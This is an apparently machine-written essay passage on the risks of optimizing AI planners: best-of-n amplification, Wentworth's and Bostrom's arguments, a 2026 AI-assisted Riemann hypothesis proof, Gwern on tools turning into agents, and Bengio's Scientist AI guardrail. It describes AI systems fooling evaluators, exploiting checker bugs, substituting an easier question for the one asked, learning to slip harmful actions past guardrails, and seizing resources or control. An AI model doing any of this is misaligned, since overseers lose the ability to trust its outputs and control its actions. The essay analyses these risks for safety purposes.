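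A very small p is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, testers would need about three million harmless answers in a row, and they would have to be able to recognize a harmful one. Even with a correct bound of one in ten thousand per answer, a service that handles a million questions a day could give 100 harmful answers daily, compared with one if it drew a single answer to each question.

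Sampling only a few answers does not protect against common faults. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers contain a confident falsehood, and the scorer favours them because it was trained on the judgments of raters who like confidence. Sixteen draws will include at least one such answer 81% of the time. Common faults are a more likely source of misleading answers than the one-in-a-million case, because a scorer that predicts what people will prefer rewards some of the same qualities as an engagement feed.

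The calculation also assumes that the program draws its answers independently and selects once, but many systems select repeatedly. If an AI agent takes 50 steps and a program picks the best of 16 options at each one, the limit for the whole sequence is a factor of 16⁵⁰, or 200 bits. Harm that happens in a single step is still fairly unlikely if each step has at most a one-in-a-million chance of harm whatever came before, because the total chance is then at most 50 × 16 in a million, or 0.08%. But the larger limit applies to harm that comes from a sequence of individually harmless steps. If the program instead lets the agent finish 16 complete attempts and picks the best, the limit is 4 bits. Wachi and colleagues' analysis covers selection among complete attempts but excludes step-by-step search. They suspect that search which keeps steering towards high scores would amplify errors more,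 but they have not shown it.

In an evolutionary loop like AlphaEvolve's, each round also changes the distribution the next round samples from. A language model that would hardly ever produce some exploit from scratch may produce it readily when the prompt contains a program that is close to it. The value of p in the first round is therefore a poor guide to its value in the tenth.

Training a model on the selected answers has a similar effect. Beirami and colleagues report that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n answers, and that other groups have trained models to imitate best-of-n directly, which avoids drawing n answers each time. Suppose a company trains a model to copy its own best-of-16 answers perfectly, then runs best-of-16 on the new model, and so on for five rounds. The result is the same as best-of-n with n = 16⁵, or 1,048,576. If the scorer ranks harmful answers highest, and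 they made up one in a million answers at the start, they now make up about 65%, although each round made them at most 16 times as likely.

A network trained on the winners copies them imperfectly and may generalize to answers that its predecessor would practically never have given. Reinforcement learning on the scorer's ratings has no n to limit it, and Gao and colleagues found that it moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does. Without a penalty on that distance, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. The extra distance did not cause proportionally more damage. At the same score from the small reward model, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true quality.

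Repetition can even help if people keep correcting the scorer. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k stages, and training a new scorer on fresh comparisons for each, would raise the final quality by an amount proportional to ln k. They assumed each new scorer is as good as the last and did not test the prediction. Fresh comparisons correct only the errors raters notice, so a falsehood that raters find convincing would become more common at every stage.

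## A planner asked to solve a problem in the open world

Suppose a research institute asks an AI for the plan most likely to cure cancer. The AI prints a plan and stops, so it is in tool mode. But its options include everything people could do by following written instructions, and it chooses among them by the predicted chance of a cure. Karnofsky and Tallinn debated a system like this in 2011. Best-of-n sampling makes a rare harmful answer at most n times as likely, but that limit is weak here because the program may have to search an enormous number of plans to find one that works.

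### Why a list of plans could be dangerous

Raymond Arnold (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrases a conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to cure cancer. Most of them achieve nothing. Because the task is hard, the plans near the top tend to include some process that predicts results, notices obstacles and finds ways around them, and he calls this consequentialism. They also tend to involve acquiring money, laboratories and influence, since these help with almost any difficult task.

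Few of these plans acquire resources in ways people would accept. A rule like "find out what works and do it" is far shorter than a description of everything people care about. Wentworth concludes that most plans powerful enough to work are hostile to human values.

This argument describes a list and involves no agent, so Wentworth expects even an honest and transparent oracle to print a dangerous plan. Arnold had first blamed optimizers that might arise inside an AI during training, the main worry of Hubinger and colleagues. Wentworth replied that the problem comes from the difficulty of the search and affects systems that only print plans as well as those that act.

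His claim about rarity can be expressed in bits. Suppose it takes 40 bits to pick out the plans that cure cancer, and another 30 to pick out those among them that harm nobody. Then only one in 2³⁰, or about a billion, of the plans that cure cancer is harmless. A program that chose one of these plans at random would almost certainly choose a harmful one.

But this assumes that the program is equally likely to choose any working plan, and no real system is. A language model tends to propose the kinds of plans people write, and people's plans for curing cancer consist mostly of laboratory work and clinical trials. If such plans can succeed, the model may find a harmless one easily, however rare harmless plans are among all possible plans. If they can't, the program has to look among plans that people would hardly ever write, where its training data gives little protection. Quantilizers have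 the same weakness on hard tasks.

In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in autumn 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested building general systems that state plans without executing them. Yudkowsky thought this helped only a little. He argued that a plan powerful enough to change the world when people carry it out can do equally great harm if its aim is wrong, while a system whose plans are too weak for that is safe but useless.

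He suspected that optimists imagine a system producing recipes for protein factories that build microscopic machines when someone asks how powerful it is, but imagine the same system giving a mathematician a hint when someone asks how safe it is. The instructions for the microscopic machines would run to megabytes, and nobody could check what each one was for.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that plans with a large impact require this kind of reasoning, but he was more optimistic. A printed plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realize where it leads. To be as dangerous as a system that acts, a system that only prints plans must therefore be more intelligent. Shah thought this gap might be large enough for people to get useful work out of such systems before they become that dangerous. His hope rests on the systems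 that Yudkowsky's choice between a rock and a world-changing machine leaves out.

### Bostrom's two places for trouble

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a tool AI as software that searches for a solution meeting the user's criterion. He saw that trouble could arise in both the solution and the search. The solution may meet the criterion in a way the user never intended, as the evolved radio did. During the search, sophisticated software has to decide which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computers. These decisions form a plan, which the software also selects, based on its chance of finding a solution in time. That plan might begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt the work.

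A person who reads the answer before acting on it can guard against a bad solution, but not against harm done during the search. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts an example from *Superintelligence* in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. All the damage happens before the proof appears, and the proof itself would harm no one.

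Bostrom's AI and the planet-converting system in Tallinn's emails can already act on the world. A program with a fixed amount of processor time and no network connection has fewer ways to manage its search badly. It would also find fewer cures, so its owners have a reason to connect it to a network.

### Plans that fool the evaluator

A planner needs some way to score its plans. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a program searching for the plan an evaluator rates highest is also searching for plans that fool the evaluator. In one of his examples, the judges are a group of people with enhanced abilities who think about each plan for 5,000 years and then write down a score. Even these judges have weaknesses, and among the enormous number of possible plans there will be one that confuses them so badly that they stop early and write down a huge number.

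Suppose honest plans score at most 90, and one plan in a billion contains a passage that makes the judges give it 100. A program that compares a thousand plans has a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a plan, while a program that compares ten billion has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. A program that finds such a plan will always choose it over the honest ones.

One proposed remedy is to improve the evaluator as the planner improves, on the grounds that checking a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner replied that checking is no longer easier when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to exploit its weak points.

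Turner thinks some kinds of choosing carry little risk. If someone thinks of five ordinary ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, the list is unlikely to include a plan that exploits a flaw in their judgement. Turner attributes the danger to designs in which a planner cares only about its rating. He hopes for systems that value the outcome itself, because they would have no reason to look for ways to fool their own judgement.

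Karnofsky's 2011 program has the design that Turner criticizes. It scores predicted outcomes rather than the text of the plan, so a persuasive passage would not raise a plan's score. But a search over enough actions would find the ones whose outcomes the prediction function most overrates, and recommend one of them.

### What a human reader adds

Karnofsky relied on a person to reject bad plans. Arnold objects that this person may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and may have to read a great many to find a good one.

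The chess adviser's remark about Madrid shows that the purpose of even a single sentence can be hidden. A plan for curing cancer might be thousands of pages long and include a step to set up a company that holds the medical records of every patient in Europe. The company would be useful for research, but it would also give whoever controlled it a great deal of power. To recognize the danger, the reader would have to work out what happens several years later, which is the kind of prediction the institute wanted the AI for.

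Wentworth thinks people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding that about half are reasonable. If good plans are much rarer, even a careful reader gets poor results. Suppose one plan in a thousand is good, and the reader approves every good plan and 1% of the bad ones. Out of a thousand plans, the reader approves the good one and about ten bad ones, so an approved plan has only a 9% chance of being good. For that chance to reach 99%, the reader could approve no more than about one bad plan in 100,000. If only one plan in a million were good, and each took an hour to read, one person would need 500 working years to read a million of them.

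Engineers could train the AI to offer only plans that seem reasonable. Arnold wasn't sure whether this would help or hurt, because it could also teach the AI to produce harmful plans that look reasonable. Suppose training raises the share of good plans to one in ten, but the bad plans are so convincing that the reader approves half of them. An approved plan then has an 18% chance of being good, which is twice as high as before but still far too low to act on.

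The institute could also test a plan first on cells, then on animals and then on a few volunteers. This would expose treatments that don't work or that quickly poison people. It wouldn't reveal what the company with the medical records might do after the treatment succeeded.

### Ngo's list

In a comment on Arnold's post, Ngo asked readers to replace "cure cancer" with other tasks and see whether the argument still worked. The table lists his tasks, whether he thinks the argument holds for each, and what would show whether someone had succeeded.

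| Task | Does the argument hold? | What settles success |
|---|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | No | The rules of chess |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very probably not | Readers' opinions |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not | A proof that others can check |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open | Customers and investors |
| Cure cancer | Open | Patients' health over many years |
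| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open | Customers and investors worldwide |
| Take over the USA | Open | Control of the country |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open | No agreed test |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument | Control of the galaxy |

The argument has the same structure in each case, so if it fails for chess but holds for the galaxy, its conclusion must depend on some property of the task that Arnold's post does not identify. That property cannot be search, since chess programs also search through actions and evaluate the consequences.

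People need a high level of agency to cure cancer, but that is weak evidence that an AI would too. Ngo argued that people are badly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess, and that less agentic systems might also beat them at curing cancer. He found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line between safe and dangerous tasks ruled out those that Einstein could do but most people cannot.

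One commenter objected that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be unsafe even when playing chess, since it might drug the grandmaster or armour its servers so that nobody could switch it off. Ngo agreed that such an optimizer is dangerous whatever the task, but he wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. If the first AI that could solve alignment were much better at research than at seizing power, people could use it before more dangerous systems existed. He compared this to asking whether the first animals to take over the world had already solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans had not, because their intelligence, although general, is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics.

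The commenters proposed several properties that might matter. One suggested that a task is safe if it is easy and isolated from the real world. On this view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, whereas founding a billion-dollar company is both hard and closely entangled with the world. Ngo accepted the general picture but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty and entanglement rather than at half or ten times that level.

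Another commenter pointed to the set of available options, which programmers can describe completely for a chess engine. A person told to win at chess would get a copy of Stockfish instead of learning the game, and a general AI might likewise look for resources before studying the board. The same applies to every task on the list, including poetry and mathematics, if the system can choose its methods.

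A third answer depends only on how hard the task is. Any AI that can do a hard enough task can also think of ways to betray the people who built it. A program might make a billion dollars just by trading shares well, but building a product in an industry with strong competitors would require it to outwit other companies, and it is a small step from there to outwitting people in general.

A problem's isolation from the world explains more of the danger than its difficulty does. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is far harder than writing a decent poem, yet one participant thought the poem more dangerous. An AI could get its poem judged a masterpiece by manipulating people, but it couldn't make an invalid proof valid that way. Difficulty still matters because it determines how far a search has to go beyond familiar plans, but it doesn't determine whether influencing people would raise the score.

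### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all inputs at which the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a regular series of known exceptions. If true, it would let mathematicians estimate precisely how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Science magazines reported it the same day, and Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) followed three days later. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,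 reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge had joked that it would exceed 250,000.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct, on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code with the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers accepted every step, and volunteers ran them on an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

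*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he directed Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him, and that one of its suggestions was enough to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

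An earlier attempt had gone differently. According to Scientific American, a team at Anthropic prompted Claude in August 2026 to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude soon gave up and worked on a related question instead, raising the proven minimum share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It had answered an easier question than the one it was asked. That is easy to see in mathematics, where 67.2% is clearly not all of the zeros, but it might be much harder to notice the same substitution in a plan for curing cancer.

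Ngo guessed that the dangerous-plan argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof supports his guess. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, notes that there was no news of Claude breaking into a university department to look for someone else's solution. Claude also didn't convert anything into computing hardware. Snider argues that AI reached superhuman ability in research before it had broad autonomy in the real world, and calls this order lucky. In Ngo's comparison, humans did this in the opposite order.

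The proof gives less support to Ngo's hope that the first system to solve such a problem would not be very agentic, because Claude is a general model that Snider describes as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. A commenter asked how such research differs from real-world autonomy, apart from the lack of robots. Claude's training and the safeguards on its computer access may also have prevented harm, so the case doesn't show that the task is safe for every system able to do it.

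The Lean checkers restricted what could count as an answer, but not the search for one. They also dealt with Turner's problem unusually well. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had begun to worry that AI agents would exploit a bug in the checker instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. He therefore built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, but nobody knows how to build an evaluator like that for plans to cure cancer.

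Nobody understands Alpöge's proof yet, and Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks show that the code proves the statement, but not why the statement is true. People can therefore rely on an answer they don't understand if something else can check it completely. Checking a medical plan is different, because the danger of a step depends on what happens after people carry it out, while a false step in a proof is false wherever it appears.

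### What the proof says about the harder tasks

Other readers took the proof as a warning. Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared it to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, as Mowshowitz reports. He expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI.

This is consistent with what Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021, that a system might prove one very hard theorem by combining a vast number of shallow patterns without becoming the sort of mind he feared. He doubted that such a system would help much with alignment. His warning is about the systems that will follow the one that produced the proof.

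In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) responds to the news and also fears that AI will soon be good enough at AI research to improve itself repeatedly. Some people had suggested that the hypothesis was just easier than expected. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, accepted this but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

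Williams allows for the opposite possibility, that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

These views differ mostly on which other tasks resemble the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky's expectation is most plausible for tasks with quick, reliable tests that training can use, such as developing faster AI algorithms, where engineers can measure speed and accuracy. Curing cancer lacks such tests because trials take years.

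Alignment is the most disputed task. Snider hopes that a model able to work through 175,000 Lean files could do the same for the billions of features inside a neural network. One commenter replied that this is good news only if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, and suspected that a lasting solution might not exist. Alignment also has no equivalent of Lean to check a proposed solution, so checking again depends on a reader who can approve convincing mistakes.

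### Answers from a single prompt

Alpöge guided Claude for months, which makes it hard to tell what a system can do when simply asked a question. OpenAI's results from October 2026 are better evidence of that. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, says that most of the results came from a single prompt. Most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

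This is close to how Karnofsky expected people to use a tool. Ngo claimed that a system need not be very agentic to do a hard task very well, and hundreds of results from single prompts support his claim for mathematics.

OpenAI obtained about one group of results for every eleven problems. At that rate, about 91% of the answers approved by the reader who lets through 1% of bad answers would be correct. When one plan in a thousand was good, only 9% of the plans the same reader approved were good. How well people can oversee a system therefore depends heavily on how often it produces good answers. A system that finds good plans for curing cancer as often as OpenAI's model solved its problems would be much easier to supervise than the one Wentworth describes.

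### Gwern on choosing what to compute

Even if a planner were safe in tool mode, people might not keep it there. Gwern's 2016 essay on tools and agents gives two reasons why agents should outcompete tools. The first is economic. An agent acts at once, while a tool has to wait for a person to read and approve its advice, so the person becomes the slowest part of the system. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about trading programs.

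Gwern's second reason is that agents should also be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which calculation to run next and when to stop will learn more from the same resources than one that cannot. These choices are actions, even if none of them affects anything outside the computer.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 possible doses, and each test shows whether one dose works. A program that chooses each test can find the dose in 10 tests by always testing the middle of the remaining range. A program that reasons equally well but receives results for 10 doses picked at random is left with about 170 candidates on average, because its data are less informative.

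Choosing what to compute does not by itself make a planner dangerous. Chess engines such as Leela already do this, and it creates no danger because every choice concerns a position on an imaginary board. But the most useful information about cancer is outside the computer. Once engineers have a program that is good at choosing its next calculation, they will be tempted to let it order experiments, hire a laboratory or request hospital records.

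In 2012 Karnofsky wanted tools to print a proposal when they needed more data, and people to approve it. This works, but it takes time. If every experiment takes a day and its approval takes another, a laboratory whose AI orders its own experiments can run twice as many as one that waits for approval. By Gwern's argument, competitors will then let their AIs order experiments too. The argument is less informative about whether a government or an industry agreement could prevent this.

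### Veedrac's tiger

A planner might also recommend running an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, LessWrong, 2022) describes a very capable language model that only continues text and has no goals or memory between questions. A user asks it how to get a large number of paperclips. The model outputs a short program that repeatedly calls the model to get the next step and carries it out, and the user runs the program.

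This is the master program that Tallinn described in 2011, except that the model suggests it. The model returns the program because a good answer to the question is one that gets a lot of paperclips, and a process that keeps acting and correcting its mistakes gets more of them than any fixed list of instructions. The model itself doesn't want the paperclips. Veedrac's point is that the danger comes from searching hard for whatever works best, and agents are a means by which that search causes harm.

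The story depends on how the model selects its answer. A language model trained to imitate people would tell the user to go to an office supplier, because that is what people say. It would propose the program only if its training rewarded answers for the number of paperclips they produce, or if people often wrote such programs. People now do, since developers began writing loops around language models shortly after the release of ChatGPT. Recommending such a program is therefore no longer unusual, and a user may well run it without wondering why the model suggested it.

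### Scientist AI

In February 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large group of colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system designed to have no goals in the world. It scores an answer by the probability that the answer is true, so an answer doesn't score higher for getting people to do something.

The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by averaging over those theories. If D is the data and T a theory, the probability of an answer is

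P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | D),

where the sum covers all the theories. A theory's own probability, P(T | D), is higher if it is simple and if it predicts the data well.

Suppose two theories could explain how a new drug works. The first has a probability of 0.7 and implies an 80% chance that the drug will shrink a certain tumour. The second has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 10% chance. The system reports 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%. A program that kept only the more probable theory would report 80%, which is too confident.

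Such a system would not have told the bakery's owner to bake 155 loaves, because 155 is not the most profitable number, however useful it would be for the owner to believe that it is. It also treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimates whether the sentence is true. An ordinary language model learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes and their attempts to persuade.

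Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for agents. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose the two theories imply a 0.1% and a 5% chance that a treatment will cause serious harm. The estimate is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 1.6%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the treatment even though the risk is below the limit under the more likely theory.

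One objection is that a user could easily turn a system that estimates truth back into a planner by asking whether each of a billion plans would cure cancer and keeping the one with the highest probability. Every answer might be honest, but the user's loop would be the search that worries Wentworth, and it would favour plans on which the estimates are wrong. The user could also ask whether each plan would cause harm, but would need a definition of harm that covers things like control of a continent's medical records.

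Selecting outputs for truth is not always safe either. In Viliam Bur's example, a patient's fatal diagnosis comes true because the patient reads it. To avoid this, the system would have to estimate what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Its makers would have to specify that condition, and the system would have to learn it correctly.

No computer can average over all possible theories, so a neural network would have to approximate the average, and its errors might be largest for unusual plans. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the approximation more accurate, and so to make the system safer as it gets stronger. In Turner's account, more computing power makes a planner worse, because it finds more ways to fool its evaluator. Both can be true, because more computing power can make the estimates more accurate and also let a planner search harder for mistakes in them.

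Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. In 2026 the design was still a research programme, while the year's famous proofs came from general models, including one that could work on a computer by itself for weeks, as we would expect from Gwern's argument. The guardrail is less exposed to competition than a Scientist AI that replaces agents, because a company could keep its agent and add the guardrail. But if the company trains the agent on which actions the guardrail lets through, the agent may learn to propose harmful actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.
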